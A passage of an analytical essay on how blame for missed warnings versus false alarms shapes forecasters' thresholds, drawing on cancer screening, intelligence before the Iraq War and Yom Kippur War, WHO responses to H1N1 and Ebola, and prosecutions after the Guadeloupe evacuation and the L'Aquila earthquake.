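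Publishing a probability doesn't help when one decision binds everyone, as when a mayor orders an evacuation. The shepherd also needs his neighbours to come. Suppose he has nine of them, and each of the ten people loses 1 on a wasted trip. In an attack, the shepherd loses 100 and each neighbour loses 10, or 190 in total. The village's threshold is then 10/(10 + 190), or 5%. If the chance of a wolf is 7%, the neighbours lose a little on average by responding, but the shepherd gains enough to compensate them and still benefit. If the chance is 3%, he still wants help, but the village as a whole loses on average by responding. Grace's argument therefore holds if we count everyone's losses, but the person most at risk shouldn't choose the threshold alone.

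Adding up losses like this requires putting a number on very different kinds of harm. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) accept this even for disasters, where the losses include human suffering.

### Harm that nobody sees

Blame is least reliable as a guide when one kind of error does harm that nobody notices. *Breast cancer screening*, published by the British Holistic Medical Association, reports estimates from the Nordic Cochrane Centre, a research group that reviewed the screening trials. For every 2,000 women screened over ten years, one avoids dying of breast cancer, 200 have a false alarm, and ten are *overdiagnosed*, meaning doctors find a cancer that would never have become life-threatening. A British review panel gave a more favourable estimate of three overdiagnosed women for each life saved.

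A woman whose doctors missed a tumour will eventually find out and may complain, but an overdiagnosed woman can't know that her cancer was harmless and may thank the clinic for saving her life. A clinic that let complaints guide its screening would therefore screen more and more women, whichever estimate is right.

Small costs shared by many people are also easy to miss. Nesse's example is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. He puts the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day at less than 1 in 100,000. If a parking space is worth $10 a day, the ban is worthwhile only if a parked car would add an average of at least $1 million in harm each time firefighters needed the hydrant. Nesse suspects, without having done the full calculation, that towns would be safer if they installed parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. No mayor would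 want to try it, because a death beside a blocked hydrant would make the news and nobody reports on drivers who have to park further away.

Blame can also lead institutions to warn too little when people don't see the harm that warnings prevent. If a town evacuates in time and nobody dies, people may overlook what the warning achieved and remember only the disruption.

Supporters of lopsided warning can reply that the most visible harm is often the largest. Deaths from an unannounced tornado matter far more than the hours people waste in basements during false alarms, so blame for misses at least encourages forecasters to avoid the worse error. This is a good reply for sudden disasters when precautions are easy. It is much weaker for screening and hydrants, where the total burden of caution is large but hard to see. Even for tornadoes, it doesn't establish how low the threshold for a warning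 should be.

### Comparing errors with harms

To judge whether an institution's warnings are lopsided by the right amount, we can compare the number of false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss with how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm for the people it serves.

In the early 2000s, the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather when the probability reached 60%, according to Roulston and Smith. If its probabilities were accurate, six out of ten warnings issued at exactly 60% would be correct and four would be false alarms. The office was therefore willing to accept four false alarms to avoid six misses, or about 0.67 false alarms per miss avoided.

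Suppose the office's users had a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, which Stephenson considers typical for people who use weather warnings. If protection costs 1, an unprotected loss costs 10. A false alarm wastes 1, and a miss costs 9 more than protection would have, so these users should accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss. The office accepted less than a thirteenth as many, which looks like serious under-warning.

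The office could answer that people stop responding if too many warnings are false. Roulston and Smith built this into the cost-loss model. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so a 60% threshold gets a 60% response. If precautions are very cheap and every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the one the Met Office used.

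But forecasters are rarely that confident about severe weather. When Roulston and Smith made high probabilities rarer, a 60% threshold was best only if the public was very intolerant of false alarms. Even then, it reduced average losses by less than 5% compared with a threshold equal to the cost-loss ratio. If the public was more tolerant, the office should have warned at a lower probability. Roulston and Smith say that the effect of false alarms on people's willingness to respond is "poorly understood", so the Met Office probably didn't know the size of the effect on which its best defence relied.

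## What decides which error is blamed

The first two views can both be right if people resent misses in some circumstances and false alarms in others. A forecaster who wrongly predicts rain makes viewers carry an umbrella they don't need, but an expert who wrongly predicts a pandemic may cost a government billions of dollars, which ministers will have to justify.

### Costs, victims and expectations

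The harm caused by acting on a warning is the most obvious possible influence on which error is blamed. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) lists the intelligence failures that researchers usually study: Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq War. It adds the Hamas attack of October 2023 as the latest case. In six of the seven, the agencies failed to foresee something. The one false alarm, about Iraqi weapons, helped to start a war. Intelligence agencies have surely raised many other false alarms, but if governments did little in response, few people had a reason to remember them. The list shows what interests scholars, so it is only a rough guide to blame.

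Blame also depends on whom the error harms. A wrong rain forecast harms each viewer only slightly, whereas Chester Zoo loses visitors and complains. A country named in a health warning can lose trade and tourists, and if it belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO), it has a say in how the organization is run. In 1970 the WHO's director-general announced a cholera outbreak in Guinea. The outbreak was real, but member states condemned him for announcing it without the Guinean government's notification. So even a correct warning can bring blame if it hurts someone with power over the forecaster.

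As with cancer screening and fire hydrants, critics respond most to harm they can see. That harm usually comes from a miss, but a false alarm can also do visible harm, as it did to the people killed in the Iraq War. Someone whose warning prevents harm may get no credit. Riehle recounts that General Martin Herem, the new commander of Estonia's armed forces, reportedly told his intelligence chief in 2018, "Failure is written into your job description". If the chief warned of war and the army mobilized, the enemy might call off the attack, and critics would say the alarm had been false. If he gave no warning and war came, they would blame him for failing to warn.

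Which error a forecaster is blamed for may depend on whether anyone asked for the forecast. The United States spends tens of billions of dollars on intelligence agencies, and Tetlock and Mellers observe that officials don't want to hear merely that the future will resemble the present. If an agency misses an attack, it has failed at the job it was paid to do. A scientist who volunteers a warning is more likely to be accused of seeking attention, and might have escaped notice by saying nothing. This would explain why weather services are blamed more for misses and academics more for false alarms, but it is a guess about how critics think.

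The evidence on unlikely dangers conflicts. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, people feared more blame for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than of a likely one. In their chapter on accountability, Tetlock and Mellers suggest that critics are more forgiving of false alarms about rare disasters, such as the September 2001 attacks or a state that sponsors terrorism acquiring nuclear weapons. They think people have great, though not infinite, tolerance for these false alarms and "little patience for misses", even from an agency that can say 99% of its reports were right. They give no data for this, and it fits the case of Iraq badly. The alarm over Iraq included the fear of a hostile state with nuclear weapons, and tolerance for it ended once the United States had invaded and found no such weapons. People may forgive false alarms about unlikely disasters only when the precautions impose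 little burden, unlike the vaccine in Caviola's first experiment.

Politicians have a reason not to state an acceptable ratio of misses to false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers point out that few would admit to tolerating any chance of missing a radioactive bomb in an American city. Taken literally, zero tolerance treats a miss as infinitely bad and sets the warning threshold at zero, so agencies would have to warn about everything. A politician who never names a ratio can criticize whichever error occurs. Party loyalties also affect which error people suspect. Tetlock and Mellers describe liberals who suspect analysts of exaggerating Iraq's weapons and conservatives who suspect them of playing down the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea.

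### American and British intelligence before the Iraq War

The last possibility is that critics blame whichever error the forecaster made most recently. After September 2001, critics said that US intelligence agencies had failed to "connect the dots", and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq they said the agencies had connected too many. Tetlock and Mellers describe such reversals as accountability ping-pong, in which criticism pushes an agency's warning threshold back and forth. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, because misses and false alarms are attacked by different critics. Tetlock and Mellers expect an agency in this position to set up offices that display its good intentions but accomplish little else.

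They present the cycle only as a hypothetical example, and the one reversal they document in any detail concerns information sharing. After 2001, reformers wanted agencies to pool what they knew, and critics faulted the CIA for staying off a shared network called SIPRNet. In 2010 a soldier in Iraq, Chelsea Manning, copied thousands of documents from that network and passed them to WikiLeaks, and the CIA's refusal then looked wise. Criticism and reform both reversed direction in this case, but that isn't evidence of whether analysts became quicker or slower to see a threat.

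To show that judgments changed after a scandal, researchers would need an agency's rates of each kind of error before and after it. The National Weather Service has such figures for tornadoes. For intelligence, the closest available data are the Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied. Riehle gives the error rates for those forecasts as 5% for false negatives and 7% for false positives, which suggests no strong bias toward either error, but Mandel and Barnes did not compare forecasts from before and after a public failure.

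The timing in the United States does fit. The agencies issued their main estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, thirteen months after the September 11 attacks. But a high warning threshold does not fully explain the miss in 2001. In August of that year, the CIA told President George W. Bush that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. It did not know the date, the target or the method, and a lower threshold would have produced more such warnings without making them more specific.

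Britain offers better evidence. In 2004, an official review led by Lord Butler examined the intelligence on Iraq. A press report reproduced by the Global Policy Forum quotes its finding that assessments tended to be "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors". As a result, worst-case estimates risked losing their caveats and becoming the accepted view. The reviewers could compare the assessments with the underlying intelligence, so this is the most direct evidence that an earlier mistake changed later judgments. It does not show that fear of blame was the reason, because analysts whom a government has fooled once may sincerely become more suspicious of it.

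*Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a section of Britain's Iraq Inquiry report, records that Butler had found signs of worst-case estimates in the assessments of 1995 to 1998, so the September 2001 attacks can't have started the habit. A more likely source is the Gulf War of 1991, after which inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than Western agencies had thought.

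Butler praised the analysts' later nuclear assessments as balanced, though we would expect these to be the most alarmist if that miss had simply lowered the analysts' threshold. He noted that the analysts openly identified where earlier assessments had been wrong and why. He was more critical of the work on chemical and biological weapons, in which analysts were readier to disbelieve Iraq's declarations. Those weapons are harder to assess because much of the equipment also has civilian uses. Iraq had also used chemical weapons before and had tried to deceive the inspectors. The analysts therefore had good reasons for suspicion that had nothing to do with their own reputations.

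Poor sources are another possible explanation. The Arms Control Association reports that Butler's committee faulted "over-reliance" on questionable human informants. Before the committee's review appeared, the Financial Times' *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) suggested that analysts naturally stress the downside of any risk, and that policymakers had wanted to stress this one. If so, the Iraq error was ordinary over-warning to an unusually receptive audience, and no swing is needed to explain it. In the American case, blame for a miss came before the false alarm, but nobody has shown that the blame caused the false alarm. In the British case, an earlier error did influence judgments, though perhaps through suspicion rather than fear.

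### The World Health Organization in 2009 and 2014

When a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", appeared in Mexico in 2009, the WHO had been preparing for a flu pandemic. Many experts had suggested that one could be as devastating as the Spanish flu that followed the First World War, according to the BBC's *Ebola*. The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its formal global alarm. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) describes how the decision backfired when the virus proved no more severe than seasonal flu and many of the WHO's expert advisers turned out to have links with vaccine manufacturers. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and some alleged it had invented a pandemic to enrich drug companies.

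Five years later, the WHO made the opposite error. It announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. An article in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ on an expert panel's report describes the WHO as "smarting from criticism" over H1N1 when it delayed the declaration.

Officials gave other reasons at the time in internal emails and memos, which the Associated Press obtained and quoted in *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, carried by CBS News. In mid-April an Ebola expert in the WHO's Africa office wrote that his team was seeing "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for experienced staff. On 4 June a colleague told Sylvie Briand, who ran the pandemic department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. She replied that declaring one would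 not help control the disease and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she and other officials sent a memo to Margaret Chan, the director-general, warning that even convening a committee to discuss an emergency "could be seen as a hostile act". Officials also worried about disrupting the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca.

None of the published passages mentions the criticism of 2009. This is only weak evidence against its influence, since officials would be unlikely to write down that they feared another embarrassment. But the memos do show that officials feared blame from the governments that an alarm would harm. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee who sat on its Ebola emergency committee, told the Associated Press that the organization tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities. The documents therefore give stronger support to the idea that blame depends on whom an error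 harms than to the idea that it depends on which error came last.

The officials worried about the public as well as the WHO. Briand said that declaring an emergency was "sort of a death warrant" for developing countries. Bruce Aylward, who led the Ebola response, said that governments reacted to the declaration by restricting travel when they should have been sending people and money. If they were right, a responsible official should count these harms when weighing the risk of a false alarm. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, compared the delay to not calling the fire department in case the trucks disturb the neighbourhood. Help did follow the declaration, including up to 3,000 American troops and more than 400 Cuban health workers, though the growing epidemic might have prompted much of it anyway.

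Honigsbaum gives more weight to an honest misjudgement. About two dozen earlier Ebola outbreaks had caused only 2,200 infections and 1,500 deaths, and experts thought such outbreaks burned themselves out. Pierre Rollin, a specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came home from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. In Sierra Leone, a British doctor heard the same from the WHO and from Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that later became the WHO's fiercest critic. Neither Rollin's agency nor the charity had declared the 2009 emergency, so fear of repeating that error cannot explain their optimism. Official figures were also encouraging, as Liberia had reported no new cases between 9 April and the end of May.

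This explains the calm of April and May better than the delay in June and July. In early June the outbreak became the largest on record, passing the 425 infections in Uganda in 2000, and WHO staff in Africa were asking for a declaration. Their superiors' replies focused more on how the countries would react than on how far the virus might spread.

The WHO was also short of staff. *Toward a Common Secure Future*, a review of four commissions on the epidemic, notes that the agency had cut nearly two thirds of its emergency response unit. A panel of experts blamed the slow response on "a hope that the crisis could be managed by good diplomacy", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*.

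The rules may also have mattered. Countries had to report a new strain of influenza, and a rule that singles out a disease gives officials some cover if the alarm proves false. For Ebola, officials had to rely more on their own judgment. Limn, a magazine, says that a new strain of influenza automatically led to an emergency declaration in 2009, while Ebola did not in 2014. "Automatically" is a little strong, because Chan still convened a committee and made the decision.

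The clearest link between the WHO's responses in 2009 and 2014 is the system for grading emergencies that it adopted after the H1N1 controversy. Honigsbaum describes the system as an attempt to make such decisions more transparent and ration the WHO's resources. It let officials treat Ebola as a "grade 2" emergency, with "moderate public health consequences", and send experts without alarming Guinea's trading partners. The criticism over H1N1 may therefore have made it easier to respond to Ebola without a global alarm, even if no official feared repeating the error.

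Other decisions also suggest that the WHO does not simply swing between over-warning and under-warning. In May 2014, while Ebola was spreading, it declared an emergency over polio, so the criticism of 2009 had not made it unwilling to declare one. Honigsbaum thinks it acted partly to protect its long campaign to eradicate polio. After the criticism over Ebola, it declared an emergency over the Zika virus in February 2016, as the ping-pong theory predicts. But when Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in 2018, the WHO's emergency committee declined three times to recommend a declaration before recommending one in July 2019. If the most recent blame decided these matters, a second large Ebola outbreak should have been the easiest emergency to declare.

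### Israel in 1973 and 2023

In the spring of 1973 Egypt appeared to be preparing for war. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought an attack unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a costly mobilization in May. No attack came. When Egyptian forces massed again in the autumn, Zeira gave the same judgment, and Israel began a full mobilization only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

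Zeira had been right in May, which may have made him too confident in October. The fable of the boy who cried wolf fits Elazar and the ministers who had backed him better, since fear of another expensive false alarm could have affected them. But they had also seen Egypt mass its forces without attacking, and it was reasonable to learn from that even if nobody had complained about the cost. General Herem's problem arises here too, because the alarm in May wasn't false if the mobilization helped to deter Egypt.

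Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, put most weight on the belief, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The false alarm in May came before the miss in October, but this mistaken belief can explain the miss even if no one feared blame.

The May mobilization cost money, whereas the October surprise contributed to the deaths of more than 2,500 Israelis in the war, and both Zeira and Elazar lost their posts over it. A forecaster who foresaw how unequal the consequences would be should have leaned heavily towards warning. But blame can affect the decision to warn only if the forecaster thinks the danger is a real possibility. An intelligence chief who puts the chance of war at 1% will stay silent even if his threshold for warning is as low as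 that of the family with the feverish child.

A similar belief features in explanations of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military's own investigation, published in February 2025, found that the military had misjudged Hamas's intentions and underestimated its capabilities. Riehle also cites the Israeli journalist Ben Caspit, who blamed a database in which decision-makers had to look up intelligence themselves instead of having it sent to them. Neither explanation depends on a fear of false alarms. But such a database could weaken analysts' incentive to press a warning, because filing a report there gives them a defence if they are blamed for a miss, without the risk of alarming anyone.

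## Legal liability for hazard warnings after Guadeloupe and L'Aquila

Most of the forecasters described so far risked criticism, their budgets or their jobs, but scientists and officials who deal with earthquakes, volcanoes and floods can also end up in court. Bretton, Gottsmann and colleagues (2015), in *Implications of legal scrutiny processes*, review six such cases. They distinguish the danger a volcano poses to the public from the danger an inquiry or prosecution poses to the people managing the volcanic risk, and they worry that these managers will protect themselves in ways that leave the public less safe.

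Guadeloupe and L'Aquila show how the law has treated false alarms and misses. In 1976 French officials evacuated more than 70,000 people in Guadeloupe because they feared a major eruption, which never came. In 2009 an Italian official told the people of L'Aquila that there was no danger, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

### The evacuation of Guadeloupe in 1976

The observatory at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, had recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month for nineteen years. In March 1976 it recorded 607, according to *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014). On 8 July the volcano exploded, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an evacuation order.

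The explosion threw out old rock, which suggested underground water had flashed into steam. Such blasts are dangerous mainly near the summit. But if fresh magma was also rising, a much larger eruption could follow, like the one that destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre on nearby Martinique in 1902. The French president had visited Guadeloupe in May and asked for a policy of zero risk.

Haroun Tazieff ran the volcanology service of the Institut de Physique du Globe, a research institute in Paris. *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (Tazieff, 1976) records that he led a team of six to Guadeloupe at the government's request. Before leaving for Ecuador, he told the prefect, the French state's representative in Guadeloupe, that no magma was involved and that signs would precede any dangerous eruption.

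On 10 August John Tomblin, a volcanologist from Trinidad whom Tazieff had recommended, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall. Two days later scientists reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean that new magma was near the surface. The glass came from an eruption in about 1530, but nobody realized this at the time. On 15 August Tomblin and two colleagues told officials that the process was "irreversible", and the prefect evacuated the area around the volcano within a day. The next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000.

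Tazieff returned at the end of August and contradicted the scientists who had supported the evacuation. On 30 August he climbed the volcano with Claude Allègre, the institute's new director, and was injured by an explosion. He still advised that people could safely return to work during the day. Allègre disagreed, and in mid-September he and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. Within days, the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States reported that ash from the July explosion contained no fresh glass, and Allègre told the prefect. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but recommended that people go home.

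*L'affaire de la Soufrière*, a French account of the dispute from Global Chance, criticizes scientists for exchanging alarming and reassuring statements without seriously debating the quality of the measurements. That criticism seems fair, since the evacuation depended so heavily on one mistaken observation.

The evacuation lasted four to six months, depending on where people lived. Nobody died, but it cost about $342 million at 1976 prices, or roughly 60% of the island's annual output. That figure excludes livestock and uninsured belongings.

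### Whether the alarm was reasonable

Hincks and colleagues tried to work out what the evidence had justified. In 2007, seven volcanologists, including them, estimated how strongly each kind of observation pointed to rising magma. A computer model combined their estimates with the observations available in 1976. Based on the evidence of 31 August, it gave a probability of about 40% for a magmatic eruption and 50% for no eruption over the three-month period the volcanologists had in mind.

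Under the threshold formula, evacuating at a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm (0.6/0.4). At Tomblin's 12.5%, a miss would have to be more than seven times as bad. Suppose we value each life at $1 million and ignore every other loss. At 40%, a $342 million evacuation is worth its cost if a magmatic eruption would kill more than 855 people on average, little more than 1% of those who left. This makes the decision look reasonable, although some magmatic eruptions are small and would have killed nobody.

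The seven volcanologists knew how the crisis had ended, and Hincks and colleagues admit that they could not fully return to the thinking of 1976. Hindsight would normally make an eruption that never happened seem less likely, so a careful forecaster in 1976 could have put the probability above 40%. The estimate also doesn't justify the full length of the evacuation. Once the report of fresh glass had been discredited in September, the probability was lower and the cost was still growing. The prefect could have been right to order people out in August and too slow to let them all back in October, although he did allow many of them to return during the day from early September.

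### Who suffered for the false alarm

Tazieff, the scientist who lost his post, had not raised the alarm. In a letter of 6 September, Allègre (1976) proposed abolishing Tazieff's volcanology service. On 27 October the institute's scientific board dismissed Tazieff as head of its volcano observatories, and he resigned from the institute. On the same day the leader of the institute's team in Guadeloupe reported no evidence of magma, so Tazieff lost his position just as his colleagues were starting to agree with him.

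We can't tell how much Tazieff's forecast had to do with his dismissal. It looks like punishment for dissent, and perhaps for under-warning, since he had reassured the public while his colleagues feared a disaster. But in his letter, Allègre gave administrative reasons. He described the service as "skeletal" and said that nobody had officially defined its relationship with the Caribbean observatories. The two men were also in a bitter public dispute, which may have contributed.

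The dispute went to court over the scientists' reputations. Tazieff brought a case over a letter he considered defamatory, and *Arrêt Mattauer c/ Tazieff* (1980) is an appeal ruling in that case. The other side argued that the letter was confidential and stayed within the limits of scientific debate.

One person also challenged the evacuation itself, contesting the prefect's orders rather than the scientists' advice. He lost in the administrative court at Basse-Terre in 1980 and took the case to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which ruled on 18 May 1983. French lawyers cite the ruling, known as *Rodes*, as an example of the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, under which an emergency can justify measures that would normally exceed an official's powers. The doctrine protects an official who orders an evacuation in good faith.

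The public, though not the courts, blamed the scientists heavily for the false alarm. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) describes a lasting distrust of science on the island, where many people still think the experts exaggerated the danger for political reasons. The evacuation had helped the government with an existing plan to move banana exports from the town of Basse-Terre to a rival port, and the town's economy suffered badly.

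### Reassurance and disaster at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes began in October 2008 at L'Aquila, a medieval city in the mountains of central Italy, and more than 100 struck in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, believed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a gas that seeps from the ground. Mainstream seismologists do not accept this method. His predictions frightened people, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm and made him take his findings off the internet.

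On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A shock of about magnitude 4 struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, who led Italy's Department of Civil Protection, phoned the regional councillor responsible, Daniela Stati, and told her never to allow such a statement again. He then said that he was sending the country's best earthquake experts to L'Aquila as "more of a media move", to calm people down. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes the call from the trial documents.

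Bertolaso also told Stati that the experts would say a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and prevented a big earthquake. This is wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 release less than 4% of the energy of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

The experts belonged to or advised the Major Risks Commission, which advises the department. They met local officials for an hour on 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings. A regional official mentioned that the police had identified the people spreading alarm. Nobody asked him about emergency plans, and according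 to people Imperiale and Vanclay interviewed, L'Aquila had none. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would allow her to "reassure the public".

A press conference followed, but the media mostly broadcast an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had recorded earlier that day. In it, De Bernardinis said "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", repeated the theory about energy, and recommended a glass of the local Montepulciano wine. The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April.

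### The verdicts

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with the manslaughter of 29 of the people who died. Many residents used to leave their houses after a tremor, but the prosecutors argued that the commission's reassurances had persuaded these 29 to stay indoors after a small shock that night. They did not accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

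In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants and sentenced them to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutors had requested, according to Discover's *The Verdict of the l'Aquila Earthquake Trial Sends the Wrong Message*. He held that the commission had a duty to inform the public as well as the government. In his view, the scientists should have considered the city's weak buildings and the number of people living in them, and should have corrected any misleading statement by officials.

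The appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014. It found that they had described the seismic danger correctly and that no rule required them to assess buildings. It also held that only the Department of Civil Protection was responsible for what the public was told, and that nobody had proved the scientists knew a public statement was planned. The judges convicted De Bernardinis over 13 deaths, cleared him over the other 16, and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended.

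Causation largely explains why the courts treated the scientists and De Bernardinis differently. To convict someone of manslaughter for reassuring people, a court must find that a particular victim would have gone outside without the reassurance. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the scientists' lawyers argued nobody had shown that the meeting affected what residents did. The public had not attended the meeting, and the formal minutes are dated the day of the earthquake. De Bernardinis, by contrast, had spoken on television. The judges' division of his case into 13 deaths and 16 suggests that they looked for evidence about each victim separately.

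In November 2015 Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, upheld both the acquittals and the remaining conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports. The court accepted that the scientists had a duty to give careful advice. But the law did not specify how to assess the risk, so the court could require only that they use the best available science, and it found that they had done so.

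Civil courts have since considered whether the victims themselves were careless. In October 2022 a judge in L'Aquila ruled on an apartment block whose collapse had killed 24 people. She cut some families' compensation by 30% because the victims had stayed inside after two tremors that night. The criminal courts had already blamed an official for persuading people to stay indoors. Both rulings can be right only if the victims in the civil case had not relied on that reassurance.

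### Whether science was on trial

More than 5,000 scientists signed a petition in support of the L'Aquila defendants, and newspapers compared the case with the Inquisition's trial of Galileo. The legal scholars Alemanno and Lauta reject this comparison in *The L'Aquila Seven* (2014). They argue that the court punished the experts for professional neglect and poor communication, since they knew that some risk of a major earthquake remained and did not tell the public. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* gives a similar reading of the trial documents.

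Alemanno and Lauta are right about the charges, but part of their summary supports the scientists' complaint. They write that the experts should also have known that the risk was higher than they had estimated. A court that jails a scientist for underestimating a risk is judging the science, whatever it calls the offence. It is also doing so after a disaster, when outcome bias is likely to affect judges as it did in Caviola's experiments. The later courts removed this part of the case by finding the assessment correct.

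The only remaining ground for conviction was De Bernardinis's false reassurance. The evidence supported saying that a large earthquake was unlikely, and he went well beyond it by saying there was no danger. He could have avoided conviction without making any prediction.

Imperiale and Vanclay are less forgiving of the scientists. After the meeting, Barberi and another defendant each telephoned Bertolaso to say it had gone "as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay conclude that some experts were naive about a political exercise or complicit in it. They think the experts escaped conviction only because Italian law defined risk assessment so poorly. This criticism has force, because a competent adviser would probably have mentioned that many buildings in L'Aquila were unsafe. However, the experts and the local authorities had known about those buildings for years, so the appeal judges thought the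 omission made no legal difference.

### Other prosecutions and inquiries

Courts have also punished people after natural disasters other than the L'Aquila earthquake. The table lists some of these cases, drawn from the review by Bretton and colleagues, Scolobig's *The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (2015), and *The legal status of Uncertainty* (2011) by Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues.

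| Disaster | Deaths | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Landslides around Sarno, Italy, 1998 | 159 | Five years in prison for Sarno's mayor, who had not ordered an evacuation |
| Storm Xynthia at La Faute-sur-Mer, France, 2010 | 29 | Four years in prison for the mayor at his first trial |
| Flood at Vibo Valentia, Italy, 2006 | 4 | Dismissal of the charges |
| Mudslides in Russia, 2000 | 8 | Compensation from the state, ordered by the European Court of Human Rights |
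| Eruption on Montserrat, 1997 | 19 | An inquest with recommendations but no penalties |
| Eruption on Raoul Island, New Zealand, 2006 | 1 | An official investigation that criticized nobody |

Mayors received the heaviest sentences. At La Faute-sur-Mer, the court considered both the lack of a warning and the fact that the authorities had hidden the flood risk so that developers could build there. An appeal court later reduced the mayor's sentence to two years, suspended. In the Russian case, officials knew that mudslides threatened the town, but they neither repaired a damaged dam nor paid for observation posts.

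The Montserrat inquest considered the deaths of people who had entered a forbidden zone although they knew it was dangerous. The jury attributed all 19 deaths to the eruption. For nine, it also found that the authorities had contributed by failing to give displaced farmers land elsewhere, which better forecasts would not have solved. For another four, it cited the decision to keep the airport open. On Raoul Island, a sudden eruption killed a ranger who was sampling a crater lake, and the investigators recommended only safer ways to monitor the volcano.

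The closest parallel to L'Aquila is a case in Chile. After a huge earthquake in February 2010, a regional governor said on the radio that there was no risk of a tsunami. Mario Ovando heard him and decided to stay home, and a tsunami killed him 20 minutes later. The navy's oceanographic service admitted that it had given officials unclear information. In December 2013 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the state to pay Ovando's dependants more than $55,000. Prosecutors also charged several officials with manslaughter, but that case ended in 2016 with payments to victims' families instead of convictions.

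On 29 October 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in the province of Valencia, Spain. The national weather agency had issued its highest warning that morning, but the regional government did not send an alert to people's phones until after 8 p.m., when many were already trapped or dead. In March 2025 the investigating judge named the region's former interior minister, Salomé Pradas, and her deputy as suspects in a negligent homicide case. The investigation has focused on the officials responsible for alerting the public, not on the forecasters.

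A miss alone has seldom led to a conviction. Courts have punished people who told the public it was safe, or who had a clear duty to act and didn't. In the Vibo Valentia case, the prosecutor accused a civil protection director of failing to issue an alert for a storm he should have expected. Experts showed that the weather models had not predicted it, and the charges failed. But the proceedings lasted about three years, and the L'Aquila case took more than five, so a forecaster may reasonably fear prosecution even if acquittal is likely.

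### Italian flood alerts after Vibo Valentia

Altamura and colleagues argue that fear of prosecution made Italian officials issue more false alerts. Under Italy's criminal code, failing to prevent an event that you have a legal duty to prevent counts as causing it, and the constitution obliges prosecutors to act when they learn of a possible crime. Altamura and colleagues counted weather alerts and severe downpours, which they defined as rain heavier than 50 millimetres an hour at one or more gauges.

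| Year | Alerts | Severe downpours | Alerts per downpour | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 5.4 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 2.8 | 65% |

They say the Vibo Valentia prosecution caused the jump to 82% in 2007. Scolobig repeats the reported rise from 37% to 65%, citing it as an example of officials protecting themselves.

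The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Officials issued slightly fewer alerts in 2007 than in 2006, and the share of false ones rose because there were far fewer downpours. By Nesse's calculations, that would happen even if the threshold for issuing an alert stayed the same. The share of false alerts then fell in 2008 and 2009, while the prosecution continued.

The percentages also match what you get by subtracting the number of downpours from the number of alerts. In 2006, for example, there were 54 alerts and 34 downpours, a difference of 20, which is 37% of 54. This calculation is correct only if every downpour had its own alert. The 2006 flood at Vibo Valentia had none, so at least one more alert that year must have been false. The true percentages could be considerably higher in every year.

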